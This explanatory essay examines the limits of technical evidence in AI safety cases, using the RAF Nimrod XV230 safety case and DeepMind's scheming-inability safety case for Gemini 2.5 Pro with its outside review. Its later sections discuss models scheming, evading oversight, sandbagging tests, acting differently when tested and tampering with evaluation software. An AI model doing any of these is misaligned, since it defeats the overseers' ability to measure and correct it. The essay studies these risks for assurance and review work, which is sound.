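# Which AI Safety Claims Technical Evidence Cannot Establish and Organizations Must Underwrite

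## What technical evidence can show about an AI system, and what it leaves to the organization

Technical evidence about an AI system is whatever someone can learn by examining or testing the system itself. It includes the results of evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do under set conditions. Companies usually run evaluations before releasing a new model. One common kind gives the model several hundred harmful requests and counts how many it fulfils. Another gives it hacking exercises and counts how many it solves. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways around the model's safeguards. Technical evidence also includes inspection of the model's internals, formal proofs and usage logs.

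Companies use technical evidence about a model to support a broader claim, roughly "this model is safe to deploy". That claim is also about the company, because it assumes that staff will notice misuse, that someone has the authority to withdraw the model and will do so when necessary, and that next month's customers will get the version that passed the tests. More tests on the model can't establish any of these assumptions. The organization has to underwrite them, which means vouching for claims whose truth depends on its own conduct and bearing the consequences if they prove false.

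### Safety cases

Older industries also had to deal with both engineering and conduct, and their main tool for this is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how offshore oil, the railways and most recently high-rise housing followed, each after its own disasters. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal instead of prescribing a design, and the operator, who knows the plant best, has to argue that the plant meets it.

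*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a safety case would involve for the most capable general-purpose models. A safety case needs an objective (what counts as safe enough), arguments, evidence, and a scope within which it holds. This is more demanding than a set of test results. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them that the risk is acceptable. Showing that the team followed good practice is not enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety-engineering critique of AI safety cases, includes among the method's defining features a process that continues after release, throughout the system's life.

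A safety case is commonly laid out as claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of an object, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a safety case for one risk, cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because the model is not capable enough. It splits attacks into conventional and novel ones and describes specific scenarios for the conventional ones. In one example, the model lets a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Nobody can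 test that directly, so the template substitutes a claim about exercises in which the solver hunts for a string of text hidden in a target system. The evidence for that claim is that the model scored no better than the apprentice baseline.

Each step down depends on a side-claim. These are that the list of scenarios is complete enough, that the exercises resemble real attacks, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a step if left unanswered. For example, Goemans and colleagues record the doubt that commercial pressure might lead evaluators to pick tasks the model performs badly on.

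The branch for novel attacks differs because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer monitors use of the model and the wider threat landscape, has a protocol for revising the safety case when something new emerges, and has an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. They list two defeaters for a fuller case to answer: harm could arrive faster than monitoring can catch it, and developers face strong incentives against shutting a model down. So although the template was designed to argue from the limits of a model's capabilities, one of its two main branches also depends on the company taking certain actions.

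The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that co-wrote this work, adds in its note *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that a full safety case would also cover organizational safety culture and the knowledge and training of staff. Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model later raised the question of whether evidence about the product can be enough by itself. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, also from the institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody yet knew how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe. Safety cases also have critics in the industries where they were first used. Habli and colleagues concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation, and that without the right attitude they can become mere paperwork, as a review found after the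 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

### Four kinds of claim

Take a company that is about to offer a model over the internet, with an argument like the one above. "Safe to deploy" breaks up into at least four kinds of claim:

1. Tested behavior. This version of the model, with these tools, scored below the apprentice baseline on these exercises.
2. Behavior in use, if stated conditions hold. Customers who get the same version behind the same filters will get no more dangerous help out of it than the testers did.
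3. Present facts about the organization. A named person can take the model offline tonight, and staff read the alerts that the monitoring system raises.
4. The organization's future conduct. If monitoring turns up a new kind of attack, the company will withdraw the model, even in a quarter when that costs it a great deal of money.

Tested behavior is the closest of these to plain fact, because anyone with the same version and set-up can run the tests again. Behavior in use is a forecast that depends on stated conditions. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The conditions can therefore lapse even if the business using the model has changed nothing.

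An outside assessor can check present facts about an organization directly, though getting access is usually the obstacle. The assessor can read the document that delegates authority to halt a release, look up which accounts hold the necessary permissions, and ask whoever is on call on a Sunday to demonstrate the procedure on a test system. That might take a day or two. By contrast, the claim that a model has no hidden objectives is purely technical, but it may be impossible to establish with any behavioral test, for reasons discussed below.

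A company's record, its performance in drills, the terms of its contracts, and the penalties it would face can make a promise about its future conduct more or less credible, but they cannot establish that the company will keep it. Nobody has made the decision yet, the people who make it may be new, and the company can often rewrite the policy first. Forecasts about a model are uncertain too, but engineers can freeze a model and run it ten thousand times under nearly identical conditions, which they cannot do with a board of directors.

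Each claim in a safety argument, at every level, has to be identified as technical or organizational, because the two kinds are mixed together. For example, "The testers drew out the model's full ability" is largely a claim about how hard some employees tried, even though it sounds like one about the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for documentation of the testing process, transcripts of individual runs and an independent review of both. These let others check the facts about the organization that the technical result depends on.

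### What a clean run of tests is worth

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that testers see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the failure rate at which a clean run would happen one time in twenty. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and warned that the risk is not zero just because none were observed.

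Three thousand trials without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1%. Supporting a rate of one in a billion, the kind required of aviation's most critical systems, would take about three billion clean trials, or 95 years at one trial a second. AI safety cases may need similarly low figures. Buhl and colleagues suggest, as a sample objective, keeping the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating this would take about thirty million years of operation without such an event. As early as 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* observed that the dependability people require of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art.

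The rule also rests on assumptions, and AI evaluations often break them.

The trials have to be independent. Test prompts tend to come in families of paraphrases, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur treats this as an approximation. By the same reasoning, a red-teamer who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the result of the last, has run one trial.

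Each trial has to carry the same chance of failure, the scoring has to catch every failure, and the unit counted has to be the one that matters. Kaur illustrates the last requirement with Anthropic's published figures for its Claude 2 model, four bad cases in 328 prompts. Users receive individual responses, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and counted prompts, so a reader cannot work out the rate per response.

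Test inputs have to resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Finding no failures on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on failures on another set unless something links the two. Kaur compared two widely used sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the attack prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows only that the attack prompts differ from ordinary use. They may be closer to what real attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

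Finally, the system in use has to be the one the testers tested. The company makes that assumption true by controlling what it ships, since statistical methods cannot.

Testing is still useful, and Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, wrote the paper partly to argue against people who conclude that it is worthless. For harms that occur about once in a hundred requests, clean results on 299 independent prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%. Most public test sets are larger than that, but they are too small for rare and catastrophic harms.

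### What evaluations can and cannot establish

A low failure rate in a given test also doesn't establish a limit on what the model can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities, because a model that has done a task is able to do it. With enough effort, they argue, evaluations can also assess how far people could misuse an existing model, provided the evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators might be better if they can retrain the model or use a version that has had no safety training. But they lose that advantage if somebody steals the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), so even this technical conclusion depends on the company's security.

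Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluations can reliably forecast the next model's abilities, because a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as the milder ones meant to warn of it. And they think evaluations cannot robustly assess what a model acting on its own would choose to do, since a capable model may recognize a test and adjust its behavior. In their view, more thorough testing of the same sort would not remove these limits.

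In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) separate the claims that behavioral tests can support from those they cannot. Tests can show that a model has a capability and can support bounds on its bias and robustness. They cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive, because a model that conceals such a property during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. Looking inside the model may help. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected 95 to 99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. But independent verifiers do not normally get the access needed to run such a check, and Seth and Sankarapu do not think these methods are mature enough to verify the claims that behavioral tests cannot.

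Kaur gives more weight to a null result, and the reasoning seems sound as far as it goes. A failed attempt to draw out an ability is some evidence that the model lacks it, if the testers have first shown that their method works on a model known to have the ability. In Kaur's example, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold toward "acceptable". Almost no laboratory reports the success rates that this calculation needs, and they would mislead if the model under test noticed the test and behaved differently as a result. Still, Barnett and Thiergart's limit on upper bounds is better read as a limit on proof. Tests can provide evidence of inability, and the strength of that evidence depends on facts about the testing that companies could publish but mostly do not.

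### Putting the company into the calculation

All of these results hold under conditions, and conditions lapse. A filter goes down, or someone ships an update without repeating the tests. Probability theory gives a simple way to include this:

P(harm) = P(harm | conditions kept) × P(kept) + P(harm | conditions not kept) × P(not kept)

The vertical bar means "given that". The following figures are invented, purely to show how the formula behaves. Say that over some period the probability of serious harm is 0.00001 if the company keeps the conditions and 0.001 if it does not, and that the company keeps them with probability 0.95. Then:

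P(harm) = 0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0000095 + 0.00005 ≈ 0.00006

Lapses are unlikely, but they account for some 84% of the total. If engineers made the model ten times safer under test conditions, the total would fall by only about 14%, to about 0.00005. Keeping the original model and halving the chance of a lapse would cut the total by about 42%.

If the company in the example instead let its conditions lapse less than about 1% of the time, most of the risk would come from the model behaving badly under the conditions the testers had set, and the engineers' time would be better spent on reducing that risk. If the model were too weak to do damage even with every safeguard off, the two conditional probabilities would be nearly equal, and the company's diligence would hardly matter. Arguing from inability is appealing largely because the developer has to make comparatively few promises.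 But the AI Security Institute expects that argument to weaken as models approach dangerous thresholds, and developers will then have to argue from safeguards. Somebody has to keep those safeguards running, so the more capable the model, the more the total risk is likely to depend on P(kept).

Evaluations provide a fair amount of evidence about P(harm | conditions kept), and testers who switch the safeguards off can learn something about P(harm | conditions not kept). Neither kind of test provides much evidence about P(kept). An assessor could apply the rule of three to the company itself, but supporting the invented 5% chance of a lapse with 95% confidence would take 59 independent occasions on which the company could have let its conditions slip and did not. Ten emergency drills without a fault are much weaker evidence, since the exact version of the rule would still allow a failure rate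 of up to 26%. Drills are also easier than emergencies because the company has no revenue at stake. An estimate of P(kept) therefore has to draw on other evidence, such as who can stop a release and what the company would lose by breaking its word.

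## The Nimrod crash of 2006 and the safety case that preceded it

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in mid-air, and exploded. All 14 people on board died, the largest British military loss of life in a single incident since the Falklands War of 1982. The year before, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod in which they rated the risk of this kind of fire as tolerable.

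The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), covers the safety case and the organizations that produced it, including whether people had read the reports they signed.

### How the fire started

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling. It left through a relief valve, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped back in through joints and seals. It then touched a duct carrying hot air at about 400 degrees, in a compartment low in the aircraft. The compartment had no fire-suppression system, and the crew could not reach it.

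The hazard built up over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that drew hot air through the duct during flight, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent air-to-air refueling equipment.

The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published after the crash by Britain's military air regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, puts the chance that no part of the aircraft failed at 50% or higher. If none did, the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and testing either one would have found nothing wrong. Finding the hazard required someone to consider the two together, and the safety case was the best opportunity to do that.

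### Who wrote the safety case and who checked it

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. The ministry's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

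BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire at the hot-air duct, was in both groups. Many of the open entries had only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that, at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone.

Neither of the other two organizations caught this. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge, also signed off without reading the reports carefully. It then had to judge the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

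Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption among people in all three organizations that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that saw an open hazard as unfinished paperwork and had little reason to read the reports closely or consult the crews.

Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than it seemed because, like a clean run of tests, it covered only the conditions in which the aircraft had flown. The permanent refueling equipment had been there for about half of that time. The aircraft were aging, and the RAF was using them more heavily, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The RAF also had a warning in November 2004, a few months before the safety case was complete, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227.

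### What an outsider could have found

Anyone who read the BAE Systems reports could have seen that two hazards in five were still open. That took no knowledge of aircraft.

Other faults were invisible on the page but easy to find with access to an aircraft, its crew or its maintenance records. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several:

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
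|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only when starting the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight by 2006 |

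The leak figure looks wrong. If it was a rate for each aircraft, forty Nimrods flying continuously would log about 350,000 hours a year and have one leak roughly every three years. The figure would be less far off if it was a rate for each coupling, but the Military Aviation Authority still calls it far too optimistic.

The people who could have corrected these errors worked at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that none of them had helped write the safety case and very few knew it existed. The full safety case was accessible only from a single computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

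The remaining faults were in the organizations, and an assessor could not have found them by examining the document or the aircraft. A signature does not show whether the signatory has read the report. An assessor would have had to question the people at the handover meetings to learn that QinetiQ's staff had not read it, or that BAE Systems had kept quiet about the open hazards. The assessor would also have had to ask why the project team never properly appointed the independent safety adviser who was supposed to audit the work.

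### Cuts, reorganization and diluted responsibility

A long chapter of the review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes the state of the ministry at the time. A government defense review in 1998 began years of savings. The logistics organization that supported RAF aircraft had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years and went through one restructuring after another. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that people who wanted promotion used to have to be on top of airworthiness (an aircraft's fitness to fly safely), but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets.

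Meanwhile the ministry dismantled many of its own checks. It abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, stopped full airworthiness audits, and removed a senior tier from the chain through which it delegated responsibility for airworthiness. The head of the Nimrod project team said he had felt "abandoned" when the tier above him was removed.

An internal team warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. In notes of a meeting that September, the team's report was dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns from junior staff at Kinloss ten years later.

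He did not think these pressures excused anyone. He singled out ten people for significant criticism: three at BAE Systems, three on the project team, two at QinetiQ and two successive heads of defense logistics. He also rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier" approach to safety, and blamed structure, culture and procedure instead. How much the cuts contributed is a matter of judgment, since they affected the whole ministry and the design flaws predated them. But they help explain why the project team's leaders gave the safety case so little attention, and why nobody above them noticed.

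### The remedies

Haddon-Cave's main proposals were about who holds authority. He recommended an independent military airworthiness authority and, in each branch of military flying, named duty holders at three levels, from the top of the service down to the unit. A duty holder is formally responsible for the risk to life from an activity and has the authority to manage it. Anyone who delegated airworthiness authority was to remain responsible for it. Engineers in airworthiness posts were to be able to contact the regulator directly, without going through their own chain of command.

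He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He wanted the regulator and the armed services to write them, with a major role for crews and maintainers, and to keep them short. He also called for a new safety culture in which people report problems, are treated justly when they do, adapt, learn and question.

The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. Two years later, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* marked many of the recommendations complete. Duty holders were in place and understood their role, but the authority had never been fully staffed, and the ministry had departed from some of the advice. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each Risk Case, the new name for a safety case. The ministry left ownership with others and had the regulator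 audit the cases. The reforms changed who answered for the risk more quickly than they improved the documents. The new name did not last, and the authority's current manual, which still calls them safety cases, acknowledges that too many were just stores of evidence with no argument connecting it.

### Whether safety cases invite this kind of failure

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, thinks the safety case method itself is partly at fault. She argues that it invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for signs that it is. According to the engineer Andrew Rae's 2014 summary of her argument on the System Safety mailing list, regulators then come to share the mindset of the people presenting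 the evidence instead of acting as adversaries.

Some of Haddon-Cave's findings support her. He complained that military safety cases were generally written to argue that an aircraft was safe, rather than to find what might make it unsafe. But confirmation bias is a fault in how people seek and weigh evidence, so it doesn't explain why QinetiQ's staff signed without reading the evidence. The method used before safety cases also missed the hazard, though the duct and the refueling equipment had been on the aircraft together for 13 years when the ministry made safety cases compulsory. The crash shows that a safety case can fail badly, but it doesn't show whether another method would have done better.

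Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist based in Germany, replied to Rae by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs, under a different system, don't suffer from the same bias. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no difference in how assessors treated them. These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Despite his criticism, Haddon-Cave told the nuclear engineers in 2017 that safety cases are "invaluable" if people use them properly.

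Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities, including safety cases, work or are worth the cost. Accident figures can't easily settle the question, because major accidents are rare and a real improvement could take decades to show up. Industries have also tended to adopt safety cases soon after a disaster, when they were changing much else and the accident rate might well have fallen anyway. Inquiries follow accidents, so they examine the safety cases that failed and seldom the ones that led somebody to fix a dangerous design.

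The effect may also vary from place to place. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the published criticism that the value of safety cases depends on the culture of regulation. If so, good results in one industry would be little evidence that safety cases work in an industry with a weak regulator or none.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

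Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, a paper for a 2024 conference on AI companies' safety policies, they name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. Haddon-Cave's diagnosis was similar, but Bloomfield and Rushby draw on critical systems more generally, such as aircraft flight control.

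Bloomfield and Rushby trace accidents of modern aircraft to the stage before verification, when engineers work out what could go wrong and what the system must withstand, and sometimes to the institutions around the engineers. They report that none came from a failure to verify that a system met its specification and safety requirements. The Nimrod fits this pattern, since its valve and duct probably did what their designers intended. In AI, they found that companies and governments concentrated on testing and adjusting the model. They warn against defining "the system" as the algorithm alone, without the people and services around it.

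Their remedy is a stricter kind of safety case, which *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) had already set out. Each step of the argument should follow deductively from the claims beneath it. Reviewers ask how much a piece of evidence adds to what they already believed, and whether it would support the opposite conclusion equally well. They record their doubts as defeaters, and the case's writers must refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk before the case is finished.

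This would have made it much harder to present the Nimrod work as complete with 40% of its hazards open, but it might not have caught H73. The project team eventually closed that entry by calling the risk tolerable, and a rule that lets people accept remaining risks works only if they judge those risks honestly and competently. A deductive argument also cannot correct a false premise about a fire-suppression system that does not exist, so someone has to inspect the aircraft.

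Anyone who inspected XV230 or asked at Kinloss could have found the facts that would have saved the aircraft. Inspecting an AI model may not be enough, and this is the weakest point of the comparison. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers don't understand in detail how a trained model works, so a diligent and honest AI company could still produce a safety case that is badly wrong. A general-purpose model also has no settled use against which to list hazards, and its operators are members of the public, some with bad intentions, rather than a trained crew like the Nimrod's.

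Haddon-Cave's advice to bring safety cases in-house needs adapting too. He gave it because outside contractors were writing about aircraft they did not fly. An AI developer that writes its own safety case already follows this advice and knows its model better than anyone, but it lacks a checker with some independence. The counterparts of the Kinloss crews, the people who know how the system is used in practice, often work for other companies that have built products on the model.

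## Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

In May 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in the research paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. In it, Mary Phuong and colleagues concluded that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Nearly all their evidence came from tests on the model. In April 2026 six outside reviewers argued that the conclusion also depended on how Google oversees its models, and that the paper gave hardly any evidence about that.

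Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. Two weeks later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) pointed out that the company still had not published the safety testing report that normally accompanies a release. Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023 and made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was coming. The public had been using the model for more than a month before anyone outside the company could read the full safety case.

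### An argument from inability

The safety case rests on two claims. One is that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing, and DeepMind thought a model would need as much of it as the most skilled humans have. Situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant facts about its own setting and use them, and here DeepMind set the bar at a "basic" level. The other claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough of at least one of these abilities. Writing H for severe harm, S for sufficient stealth and A for sufficient awareness:

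H requires (S and A)
not S, or not A
therefore, not H

The logic is valid, and it doesn't require DeepMind to show that the model's goals are good, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

DeepMind set the stealth bar so high because it compared models with employees. It considered three ways a model working inside the company could do damage: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, and steering people into bad decisions. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI model under similar oversight would have to be as good at hiding as those people. This argument works only if Google oversees its models at least as closely as its staff, so its conclusion about what a model is unable to do depends on a claim about the company's conduct.

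DeepMind's safety case can withstand an error about one of the model's abilities, because it claims that harm requires both stealth and awareness. Suppose, for illustration, that after the tests there is still a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough awareness. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. But the safety case has no backup if harm doesn't require both abilities, and a 10% chance of that would account for most of the remaining doubt. The two abilities may also not be independent, because a model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could hide both.

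### How the model scored

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model plays a customer support agent who can close more tickets by breaking the company's rules if an overseer does not catch it. The awareness tests mostly measure whether the model notices and removes a restriction in its own setup that stops it from finishing a task, such as a filter on swear words when the task is to write an angry email.

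According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the model solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests. It failed all 50 trials on each of eight awareness tests, which by the rule of three supports a success rate below about 6% on each. Its best awareness result was 46%, on a test where it had to give itself access to a disabled tool. It succeeded about 45% and 35% of the time on two of the stealth tests, similar to people's results.

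Google described the stealth results as moderate and the awareness results as poor, so the safety case relies mainly on the model's lack of awareness. This is the weaker basis because failed attempts at stealth are easier to detect. A model that can act covertly one time in twenty will probably be noticed in the other nineteen, but one that works out its situation equally rarely isn't exposed by its failures. People can also give the model this awareness by putting the relevant facts in its instructions.

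### The outside review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents. They used Assurance 2.0, the strict form of safety case that Bloomfield had developed with John Rushby, and tried to show that the system was not safe, to counteract confirmation bias.

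Their final list had 20 defeaters. To their credit, Phuong and her colleagues at DeepMind had already noted ten of them in their own paper, including that AI models may act too fast for people to check and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. But Assurance 2.0 requires an answer to every defeater, and DeepMind said only that it expected its case to hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why it accepted them.

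The awareness tests also overlap. Nine of the eleven check whether the model realizes that it has to change a configuration file before it can finish a task. The other two involve a broken tool and information held in logs. Barrett and colleagues therefore count about three distinct tests. A model might also fail them because it gives up easily or uses software poorly, rather than because it lacks awareness. Barrett and colleagues thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that the two on which the model scored about as well as people were weak evidence against it.

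The reviewers graded the strength of the evidence in words, because they thought numerical estimates would be too subjective.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in actual use | Weak |
| It does not reliably notice and remove restrictions on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
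| It lacks the basic awareness that would matter in actual use | Weak |

The grades drop because a company that deploys the model may give it detailed instructions, tools, access to internal documents and a memory that lasts from one session to the next. Any of these could give it awareness it did not show in a short test. The reviewers divided a deployed system into eleven components, including the people who review its work, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself. That seems slightly harsh, since the awareness tests let the model run commands on a computer. But the tests mostly covered single sessions and did not include the company's own monitors or reviewers.

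The reviewers could not tell what a fuller test should have included, because DeepMind had not described the deployment setting. Its safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. The safety case also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

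### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers also looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without hiding anything. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues put the losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with privileged access made one bad change that ordinary controls failed to stop.

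Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so of the two incidents, only CrowdStrike meets it. Both were accidents, while DeepMind was writing about deliberate sabotage. DeepMind could reply that checks designed to catch saboteurs may work even if checks for honest mistakes sometimes fail.

I don't think that reply would rescue the claim, though.

A saboteur with the same access could make the same change and would need to go unnoticed only until the update went out. The prospect of losing their jobs or going to prison helps deter people in that position, but it is unclear whether anything comparable deters a model. The reviewers mention a third case, at the French bank Société Générale, where a trader hid unauthorized bets that cost the bank billions of euros. He did use stealth, but he was a fairly junior employee, which suggests that getting past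 ordinary oversight does not require an exceptional gift for deception.

A model can cause some harms without either ability. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer lets a coding assistant change the settings of a live system, a colleague approves the change because it looks plausible, and the system fails under normal load. Phuong and her colleagues worded their main claim so broadly that it covers accidents like this, which they did not intend. Narrowing the wording would fix that, but Google would then need a separate argument about accidents, largely about how carefully its engineers grant access and review changes.

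### Four gaps that tests on the model leave open

The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case has not established its conclusion. In two, they criticize DeepMind's reliance on its tests and on human oversight. In the other, which is more general, they argue that tests on a product can never justify deploying a system capable of severe harm unless the developer also provides assurance about its processes and its organization. Barrett and colleagues identify four ways a safety case based only on the product can fail.

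Google ran the stealth and awareness tests on the March 25, 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not repeat them on the May 6 version. Google reasoned that its alert thresholds are well below the dangerous level, so if a model stays under them, its successor is unlikely to reach that level before the next round of testing. It did repeat some hacking tests, because the March version had crossed an alert threshold for hacking. This policy is reasonable if abilities grow smoothly, but Google's conclusion about stealth and awareness in the May version is a forecast based on tests of the March version.

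Google could close most of this gap with technical evidence by rerunning the tests on every version. Someone would still have to make sure that no untested version is released and decide which changes are big enough to matter. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy on severe risks, requires a full reassessment of a later version only if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Outside reviewers also have trouble keeping up. Their work took three months, twice the time between the March and May versions, and DeepMind had expected its safety case to cover only immediate successors within four months.

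The tests may be faulty. A bug in the testing software can make a capable model look incapable, and a model that writes code inside the company might be able to tamper with the software that tests it. Google said it did basic spot checks on samples of the stealth and awareness tests to see that the model's instructions and the computer's output were correctly formatted. It also used AI to look for obvious cheating and found none, but it reported no independent verification of these tests.

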